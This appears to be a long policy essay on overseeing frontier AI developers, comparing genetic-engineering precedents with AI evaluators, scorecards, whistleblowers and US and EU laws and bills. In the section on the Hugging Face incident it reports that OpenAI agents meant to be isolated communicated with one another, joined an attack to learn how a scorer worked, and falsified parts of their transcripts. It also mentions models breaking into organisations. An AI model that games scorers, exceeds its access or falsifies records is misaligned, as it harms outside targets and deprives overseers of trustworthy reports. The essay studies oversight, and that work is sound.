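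Governments could also block modified crops, because companies needed approval to sell them in the European Union and member states voted on contested applications. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. Approval by the Council of Ministers required 62 of its 87 votes, and the other ten member states had only 57.

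The European Commission could still have approved a crop when ministers failed to agree, as it had in 1997 with a modified maize that most governments opposed, but this time it did not. No new crop or food got through the main approval procedure from October 1998 until May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. By then the EU had its labelling and tracing rules. The moratorium was never written into law, so its opponents had no law to repeal.

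The halt also had a large gap. Consumers kept food they could identify as modified off the shelves, but Europe went on importing modified soya that it had already approved, mostly for farmers to feed to their animals. Shops did not have to label the meat, milk and eggs from those animals.

### The trade ruling and the cost of refusal

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed completing its approval procedure, both in general and for 24 of the 27 products at issue. It also ruled against six member states' bans on crops that the EU had already approved, because those governments had not based the bans on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe, or whether a country may refuse it.

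The ruling had little effect on what Europeans ate or grew. The general halt was already over, supermarkets still avoided labelled products, and the United States never imposed the trade penalties it had threatened. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban the growing of an approved crop on grounds other than safety, and more than half have used that power.

The evidence on human health mostly goes against the people who refused modified food. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The evidence on farmland is more mixed. In British field trials published in 2003, fields of modified beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, because the weedkillers used on them worked so well. Fields of modified maize had more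 of both. Environmental campaigners had therefore found a real problem with how farmers used certain modified crops, but it did not apply to modified crops in general.

American officials and farm groups put the lost maize sales at about $300 million a year. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that farmers who adopted genetically modified crops had 22% higher yields and used 37% less pesticide on average. The gains were largest in poor countries, so European farmers probably gave up less than these averages suggest. Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European caution did the most damage in Africa, where governments copied it and farmers went without crops that might have helped them. If he is right, much of the harm fell on people who had no vote in Europe and far less to eat than Europeans.

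Safety was a weak reason for a halt of more than five years, especially for crops that the EU's own scientists had already cleared. The demand for labels was better justified. People may reasonably want to choose their food for reasons other than safety, and they could not do so while exporters mixed modified and conventional beans.

### The scientist who broke the rule

Asilomar had put off the question of altering human genes. For decades most scientists accepted that nobody should make genetic changes that children would inherit, but countries enforced this differently. Cook-Deegan, writing in the 1990s, found that Germany had made such changes a crime and that Britain's licensing authority could not permit them. In the United States, the NIH's DNA committee had only announced that it would "not at present entertain" such proposals.

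In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 so that they would resist HIV, although doctors had safer ways to prevent infection from their father. The edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. A third edited child was born the next year.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting edited human embryos, as He Jiankui had done, but provided no serious penalty. A Shenzhen court therefore convicted him in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally, after finding that his team had forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited human embryo in a serious case can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

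The norm had failed to stop He, but it affected what happened next. Scientists condemned him within days, and prosecutors and legislators had a widely accepted standard to enforce. When Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called it premature. That year 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted governments to commit publicly, because a consensus among researchers had not been enough.

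Several American scientists knew about He's plans beforehand. Some tried to talk him out of them, but none alerted the authorities or the public in time. Commercial interest has since grown. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing and promised not to use it unless research showed it was safe.

### Which conditions AI shares

As with gene splicing in 1974, only a few organisations can do the most advanced AI work. But investors and customers pay for frontier models, so there is no counterpart to the NIH that could attach safety rules to its grants. A government that simply refused to support the work would be unable to control it or see much of it, as American officials were with in vitro fertilisation.

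The biologists also gave up far less than AI developers would in a slowdown of a year or two. They delayed some experiments for months, they had no sales to lose, and a conference was already planned to end the delay. Vermeer suggests that the governance of genetic engineering might suit AI that is both dangerous and widely accessible. That seems doubtful for AI that people can build without a public grant or a university laboratory, because biologists' reliance on these made them easy to regulate.

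Cambridge is a better precedent for governing companies, because its ordinance applied to research regardless of who funded it. The council could justify inspecting a laboratory on the grounds that neighbours might catch something from it. A model trained in a data centre may cause harm anywhere in the world, so a town has a much weaker claim to regulate it. States and national governments do not have that problem, and they could copy the board's method, in which residents without a stake question rival experts and then write rules that a public body enforces.

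Europe's campaign against genetically modified food is the closest parallel to a campaign against AI companies, since it defeated large firms that wanted to sell a finished product. But European supermarkets could replace modified soya cheaply, and their customers barely noticed. A hospital or bank that gave up AI would lose something it values. It could more easily refuse to buy any model that lacked an independent audit, and if enough large customers did the same, developers might compete to meet the demand. European governments also had to approve a crop before it could go on sale, so they could block one by failing to agree. In the United States, a deadlocked Congress leaves AI developers free to release their models.

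A scientist with a small team would struggle to train a frontier model in secret, because training takes so many chips and so much electricity. But a developer could break a rule inside its own data centres, where the only witnesses might be its staff and a few invited outsiders. He Jiankui's confidants had been in much the same position, and there was no obvious authority for them to tell.

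## How outside monitoring exposes what companies do

In 2026, AI's outside monitors learned far more about frontier developers than outsiders had known before, but few could do much with that knowledge. Similarly, He Jiankui's confidants knew about the danger in advance but did not prevent it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that the US Congress seemed to neglect supervising federal agencies because critics had noticed only one kind of supervision. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

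McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that nobody objects to, and it misses many violations because it sees only a sample. With alarms, the people affected do most of the searching at their own expense, and politicians get the credit for helping them.

But people can raise an alarm only if they know something is wrong. A family notices when an agency refuses it a benefit, whereas nobody outside an AI company notices when a model misbehaves in training, so AI needs patrols more than most fields do. Private AI inspectors, however, lack the kind of power Congress has to summon an agency's director or cut the agency's budget after a bad inspection.

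| Monitor | Type | Access | Product | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators such as METR | Patrol, by invitation | Models and internal data that the company agrees to share | Reviews and investigations, often redacted | The company, or legislators if they choose |
| UK AI Security Institute | Patrol, by invitation | Models, under voluntary agreements | Private findings for developers and some public reports | The company and British ministers |
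| Scorecards | Patrol of public documents | Published policies, test results and survey answers | Grades | Customers, investors and journalists |
| Whistleblowers | Alarm | Whatever their jobs show them | Complaints and documents | Regulators, attorneys general and courts |
| Journalists and incident databases | Alarm | Sources, leaks and harm that is already public | News stories and searchable records | Politicians, customers and other monitors |

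### What evaluators get from being invited

When METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude, some people called the work an audit. METR rejected the label in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which describes the tests as informal pilots that were done under non-disclosure agreements and provided no meaningful oversight. Its later work has been much more thorough. In 2026 it investigated an incident, reviewed companies' risk reports and spent weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

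METR does not accept payment for assessing companies, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. In August METR reported that donors had committed about $71 million in new funding over six months. That money lets METR work without payment from the companies, but it does not give METR access to their data centres. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement, because anyone can download the weights. It needs a developer's permission to test a model that the developer keeps private.

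The UK AI Security Institute is a publicly funded government body, but it too needs developers' permission to test their models. Leading developers agreed in 2023 to give it access. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had given access before release.

Cooperation later improved. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The institute's American counterpart had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. These fixes are good evidence that evaluators can change what a company does, but OpenAI already had a strong reason to make them, since attackers could have used the flaws against its customers. Evaluators' influence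 would face a much harder test if acting on a finding meant delaying a profitable model for a long time.

Evaluators have also changed what companies write. During a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) asked for further evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate research. METR expected Anthropic to publish a corrected version. A better-argued report helps readers, but it doesn't show that the company handled its models differently.

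Even with full access, evaluations would have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to learn from test results how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems get more complex, and called testing many agents together "a mess".

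### Six days at OpenAI

In July, many agents acting together attacked Hugging Face in the year's best-known incident. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood to its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found there.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

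Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. This is a problem for any monitor, because transcripts are the main record of what an agent did. There were also far too many transcripts for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The researchers first questioned how it had assembled the data, and later pointed out that the data were incomplete. Each time, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data, for a total of six days. Within three weeks, their complaints had changed what the company disclosed.

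However, OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, including interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. Without the training data, the researchers could explain what the agents had done, but could say much less about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

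OpenAI also took part in the editing. It could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit in a footnote that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Donations can't fix this problem, because investigators who hope to return still need the company to invite them.

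One reader, commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, said that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent investigation while demanding extremely restrictive terms. The reader wanted developers to give investigators the kind of access that air-crash investigators have, and thought the law should require this after serious incidents.

### Who controls what embedded evaluators publish

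In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full reports.

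The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. The fear has some basis, since METR had disclosed in August that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

The agreements that followed were better than the companies' opening position, but they vary a lot. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models.

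| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Risks, incidents and company practices | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Whether models could covertly work against their developer |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
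| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Anthropic must approve | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | None reported | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI says it will share "selected" models, which supports his argument.

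A different problem arose when Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture offended Anthropic, it could lose the joint business as well as the evaluation contract.

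Evaluators can also be too accommodating about participation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers, allowed companies to withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability. It also tells staff not to comment on companies based on non-public information, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). A METR employee who saw something alarming would therefore have to rely on the agreed reporting process to make it public.

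### What Anthropic removed

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from an earlier agreement, separate from the embedding. According to METR's account, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with important staff, but withheld a few items as too sensitive.

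METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, as well as analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Readers would need that analysis to judge how urgent the situation was.

METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. But METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence, which makes the redactions more damaging. If the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, a trustworthy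 summary would have been nearly as good as the original.

Anthropic had been much more open about whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work. In March it withheld only five passages from a report on that risk, and METR (2026) judged that the public lost little as a result. Rivals would gain far more from knowing how Anthropic had sped up its research, so the company hid the most about the subject that is most important to anyone trying to limit the pace of development.

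Anthropic reasonably argues that publishing the full report would help other developers go faster, but that is not a reason to withhold it from a few officials who can keep secrets. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic.

METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders without access to the private version could not have found this for themselves. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, promised the company's own analysis and new safety and security measures within weeks. He did not promise to slow down in his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces.

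### Grading what companies publish

Outside groups can compile scorecards on AI companies without being invited, because they mostly use public documents. The best known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 call for a moratorium. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing, and sent the companies a survey. A panel of independent experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

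Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers) got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities.

Graders can check whether a policy exists and how specific it is, but they can't see whether staff follow it as a launch approaches. Anthropic had the highest score in December. Two months later it removed its pledge to pause, and in July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. The grade was based on how Anthropic's safety documents and disclosures compared with its competitors', which is a poor guide to how its agents will behave in a test.

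In 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, though some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

Trackers of individual promises cover less, but companies find them harder to satisfy with paperwork. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. When the deadline passed, the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed it. xAI published the new framework in August. The embarrassment may have helped, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

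### What employees can safely reveal

Employees know things that no scorecard can capture, and companies have sometimes made it costly for them to talk. In May 2024 Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could make up most of their pay. Within days Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Few disclosures about an AI company have had such a quick and specific effect. The policy embarrassed OpenAI in front of the researchers it was trying to recruit, and dropping it did not delay any product.

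Whistleblower laws give employees only partial protection because they mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and a developer can do many dangerous things without breaking a law. California tried to fill this gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

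California's list includes neither the press nor outside evaluators. That omission became more important in October, when OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

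The public evidence does not show who is right. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less. Developers could reduce that fear by guaranteeing in writing that conversations with evaluators are protected, and legislators could add evaluators to the list of people employees may report to.

### Journalists and incident databases

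People who cannot go to an authority often go to a reporter. Reporters supply most of the material for the AI Incident Database, a public collection that passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that automatically gathers cases from the news. These records help researchers find patterns in harms that happen in public, such as fraud with fake voices. But a rising total may only mean that journalists are paying more attention, and the databases contain little about what happens inside developers.

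If an incident like the Hugging Face attack stayed within a developer's own computers, no outside victim could report it, and it might never reach a database. In September Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, though he wanted one. He said other companies lacked one too.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

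The most successful fire alarm so far concerned who would own and control OpenAI. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled and which capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health and education.

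In the United States, state attorneys general protect charitable assets. Those of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, could go to court if the nonprofit gave up its assets too cheaply or abandoned its purpose. More than 50 California nonprofits petitioned their attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers asked both officials to keep the nonprofit in control, in a public letter called "Not For Private Gain".

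On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan to end that control, saying it had done so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Negotiations over the details continued until 28 October, when both allowed a revised restructuring to go ahead.

| | Structure before | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit | The new corporation's own board | Nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them |
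| Investors' profits | Capped, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's share | Everything above the caps | Shares, in an amount to be decided | About 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises enough |
| Safety | Board committee could delay a release | No detailed terms | Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release; on safety matters, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission |
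| State oversight | General charity law | General charity law | Written commitments to both states, including notice to Delaware of major governance changes |

The campaigners succeeded in keeping OpenAI under the nonprofit's control, but most of the enormous profits that the old caps anticipated will now go to shareholders if OpenAI ever earns them. That control may also be weaker than it appears, because all but one of the nonprofit's directors initially sat on the corporation's board as well. The attorneys general required a second nonprofit director who isn't on the corporation's board within a year, but those two would still be a minority.

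Other pressures pushed in the same direction. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was suing to stop the conversion. The attorneys general could also hurt the company just by delaying, since the investment firm SoftBank could cut billions of dollars from its funding if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Even so, OpenAI's own explanation for its reversal in May is unusually strong evidence that outsiders changed a developer's plans.

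As McCubbins and Schwartz would have expected, the burden fell on the people who raised the alarm. OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, and in October 2025 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* noted that there were more than people had realised. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. A large company can easily afford such a dispute, but the legal bills alone may discourage a group with a handful of staff from speaking out again.

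### Who could act on what METR found

No American official had comparable authority over the pace of research at Anthropic, so METR's November report had no obvious recipient with the power to respond. Congress could become one. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' oversight plans for 2027 include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Committee chairs will be able to subpoena what the companies have redacted, but without a new law they cannot order a developer to change its training.

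Courts could also hold developers responsible. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American judges decide negligence by asking what was reasonable, which may be a stricter standard than usual industry practice. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs lacked one too. A developer that ignored an evaluator's published warning could face a similar argument. But a lawsuit requires an injury, and evaluators are trying to warn people before one happens.

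## How regulation changes a developer's choice

A regulator can punish a developer for breaking a safety rule before anyone gets hurt, whereas a lawsuit requires an injury. The threat of punishment should make a developer more careful if the penalty would outweigh what it could gain by racing. As of early December 2026, no American AI safety law in force carried a penalty that large.

### Adding a fine to the game

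In the game between developers A and B, each gets 3 if both pace and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose a law forbids racing, and a regulator catches a racer with probability p and fines it F. The expected fine for racing is then pF.

- If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 − pF by racing.
- If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 − pF by racing.

Once pF exceeds 1, A and B each do better by pacing, whatever the other does. But the prize may grow, for instance because the winner's models would speed up its own research. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, A gets 10 − pF by racing while B paces, so pF has to exceed 7 for pacing to be A's better choice.

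| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed, if the prize is 4 | Fine must exceed, if the prize is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 7 |
| 50% | 2 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 28 |
| 10% | 10 | 70 |

Legislatures often write a fine into law as a fixed sum, which has less effect as the stakes rise. A fine of 5 with a 50% chance of detection makes the expected fine, pF, 2.5. That is plenty when the prize is 4 but far too little when it is 10. With a prize of 10, A prefers to race if B paces (a payoff of 7.5 rather than 3) but to pace if B races (0 rather than −1.5). This is a game of chicken, which tends to end with one developer racing while the other holds back, so a middling fine can reward whichever company is boldest.

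Lawmakers can tie the fine to a company's turnover, so that it grows with the business. They can also pay for better monitoring, since doubling the chance of detection halves the fine needed to deter a violation.

Stop power works differently from a fine because it takes away the prize. Suppose officials halt a lone racer in time with probability q, and a halted developer gets 0. Racing alone for a prize of 10 is then worth 10 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than the 3 from pacing once q exceeds 70%. If the prize rises to 100, q has to exceed 97%, while a fine would need a pF above 97. The necessary fine keeps growing with the prize, whereas the necessary q stays below 100% however large the prize gets. A regulator would struggle to reach 97%, since it would have to learn about a dangerous training run early and be confident enough to act.

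### Five parts of an AI law

Real AI laws require particular precautions rather than forbidding racing, and their effect on a developer depends on up to five parts. The trigger sets which developers and models the law covers, usually by revenue or by the number of calculations used in training. The duty is what those developers must do. Verification is how officials check whether they have done it, so it largely determines p. The sanction determines F. Some laws also include a fifth part, stop power.

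The European Union and several American states have passed laws on the most capable models, including California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the main duties | Training above 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Training above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
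| Duty | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Verification | The European Commission can demand documents and test the model | Incident reports and whistleblowers, with no compulsory outside audit | Incident reports, and a new state office that registers developers and writes rules |
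| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Stop power | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market | None | None |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Article 101 of the AI Act sets out the European fine. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* reproduces New York's penalty clause, and Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that only the state's attorney general can sue for California's penalty. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as "closely related" statutes.

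A developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion that broke the European rules could be fined up to 3% of that, or €1.5 billion, which is about 11 days' sales. Treating euros and dollars as equal, New York's $3 million is about half an hour's sales for the same company, and California's $1 million is about ten minutes'. State fines apply to each violation, so they can add up, but New York would have to prove about 500 repeat violations to reach €1.5 billion.

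Even the European fine might not deter a company that expected to gain a lead of several months. The Commission's other powers probably matter more. Unlike an invited evaluator, it can fine a developer for refusing access to a model. It can also order the developer to withdraw the model from a market of about 450 million people.

The state fines were once higher. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for lower fines, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest".

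California and New York also let each developer set many of its own obligations. They can fine a company for breaking its safety framework, but the company decides what to promise in it. A cautious lawyer would advise promising little, in vague language. A developer can also revise a promise that has become inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed its pledge to pause.

Regulation is also weak on models that developers keep for themselves. The EU's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, so a model used purely for its own research can escape them. California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. These summaries give officials some warning but no authority to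 intervene.

### What Washington could stop

The federal government had added mostly voluntary measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. According to AP, the accord that he and six technology chiefs signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that broke it would risk only its reputation and the president's displeasure. In the game, an auditor raises p, the chance of detection, but pF is still zero if F is zero.

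Three bills would go much further.

| Measure | What government could stop | Who would decide | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | Nobody | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Before two House committees, while a sponsor rewrites it |
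| AI Kill Switch Act | A system in use, after certain serious incidents | Department of Homeland Security | Before a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Release of superintelligence, and advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Congress, through the ban itself | Introduced in both chambers |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July. The bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from human control.

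The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed auditor, which it calls an independent verification organisation. The auditor could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report, and an official could examine the original to decide whether the developer had removed too much. If that rule had been in force, Anthropic could not have had the final say over what it removed from a compulsory audit.

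An emergency could then unfold like this:

1. The auditor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which can halt training and internal use as well as sales. It lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
4. If the Secretary still finds an imminent risk, a final order follows for 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.

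The order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which closes a loophole. A company that defied it would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. One with annual sales of €50 billion takes in more than ten times that every day and might decide to pay. Its executives would find it harder to ignore prison sentences of up to ten years for wilful violations.

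The same section would also take some power away from the government. Federal officials, including the president, would have to use this procedure to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In 2026 the administration used export controls and informal pressure to delay releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the bill, a developer could challenge such a restriction in court if officials had imposed it because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a great deal would depend on one Cabinet secretary's judgement.

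### Kill switches and a ban

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

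Yet the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and the agents were using a model that OpenAI had not released. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that both limits applied.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies rather than the government to control the switch. That would help a developer that wanted to stop its model, but it would not help the government if the developer refused.

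The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to what campaigners for a halt want. Crowell & Moring report that its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Existing models had arguably met the first two by the autumn. The bill could therefore ban models already on sale or only models that do not yet exist, depending on how many criteria a model has to meet.

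Senate majority leader John Thune was also negotiating a Senate bill with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe releases. The senators had not published the text by mid-September.

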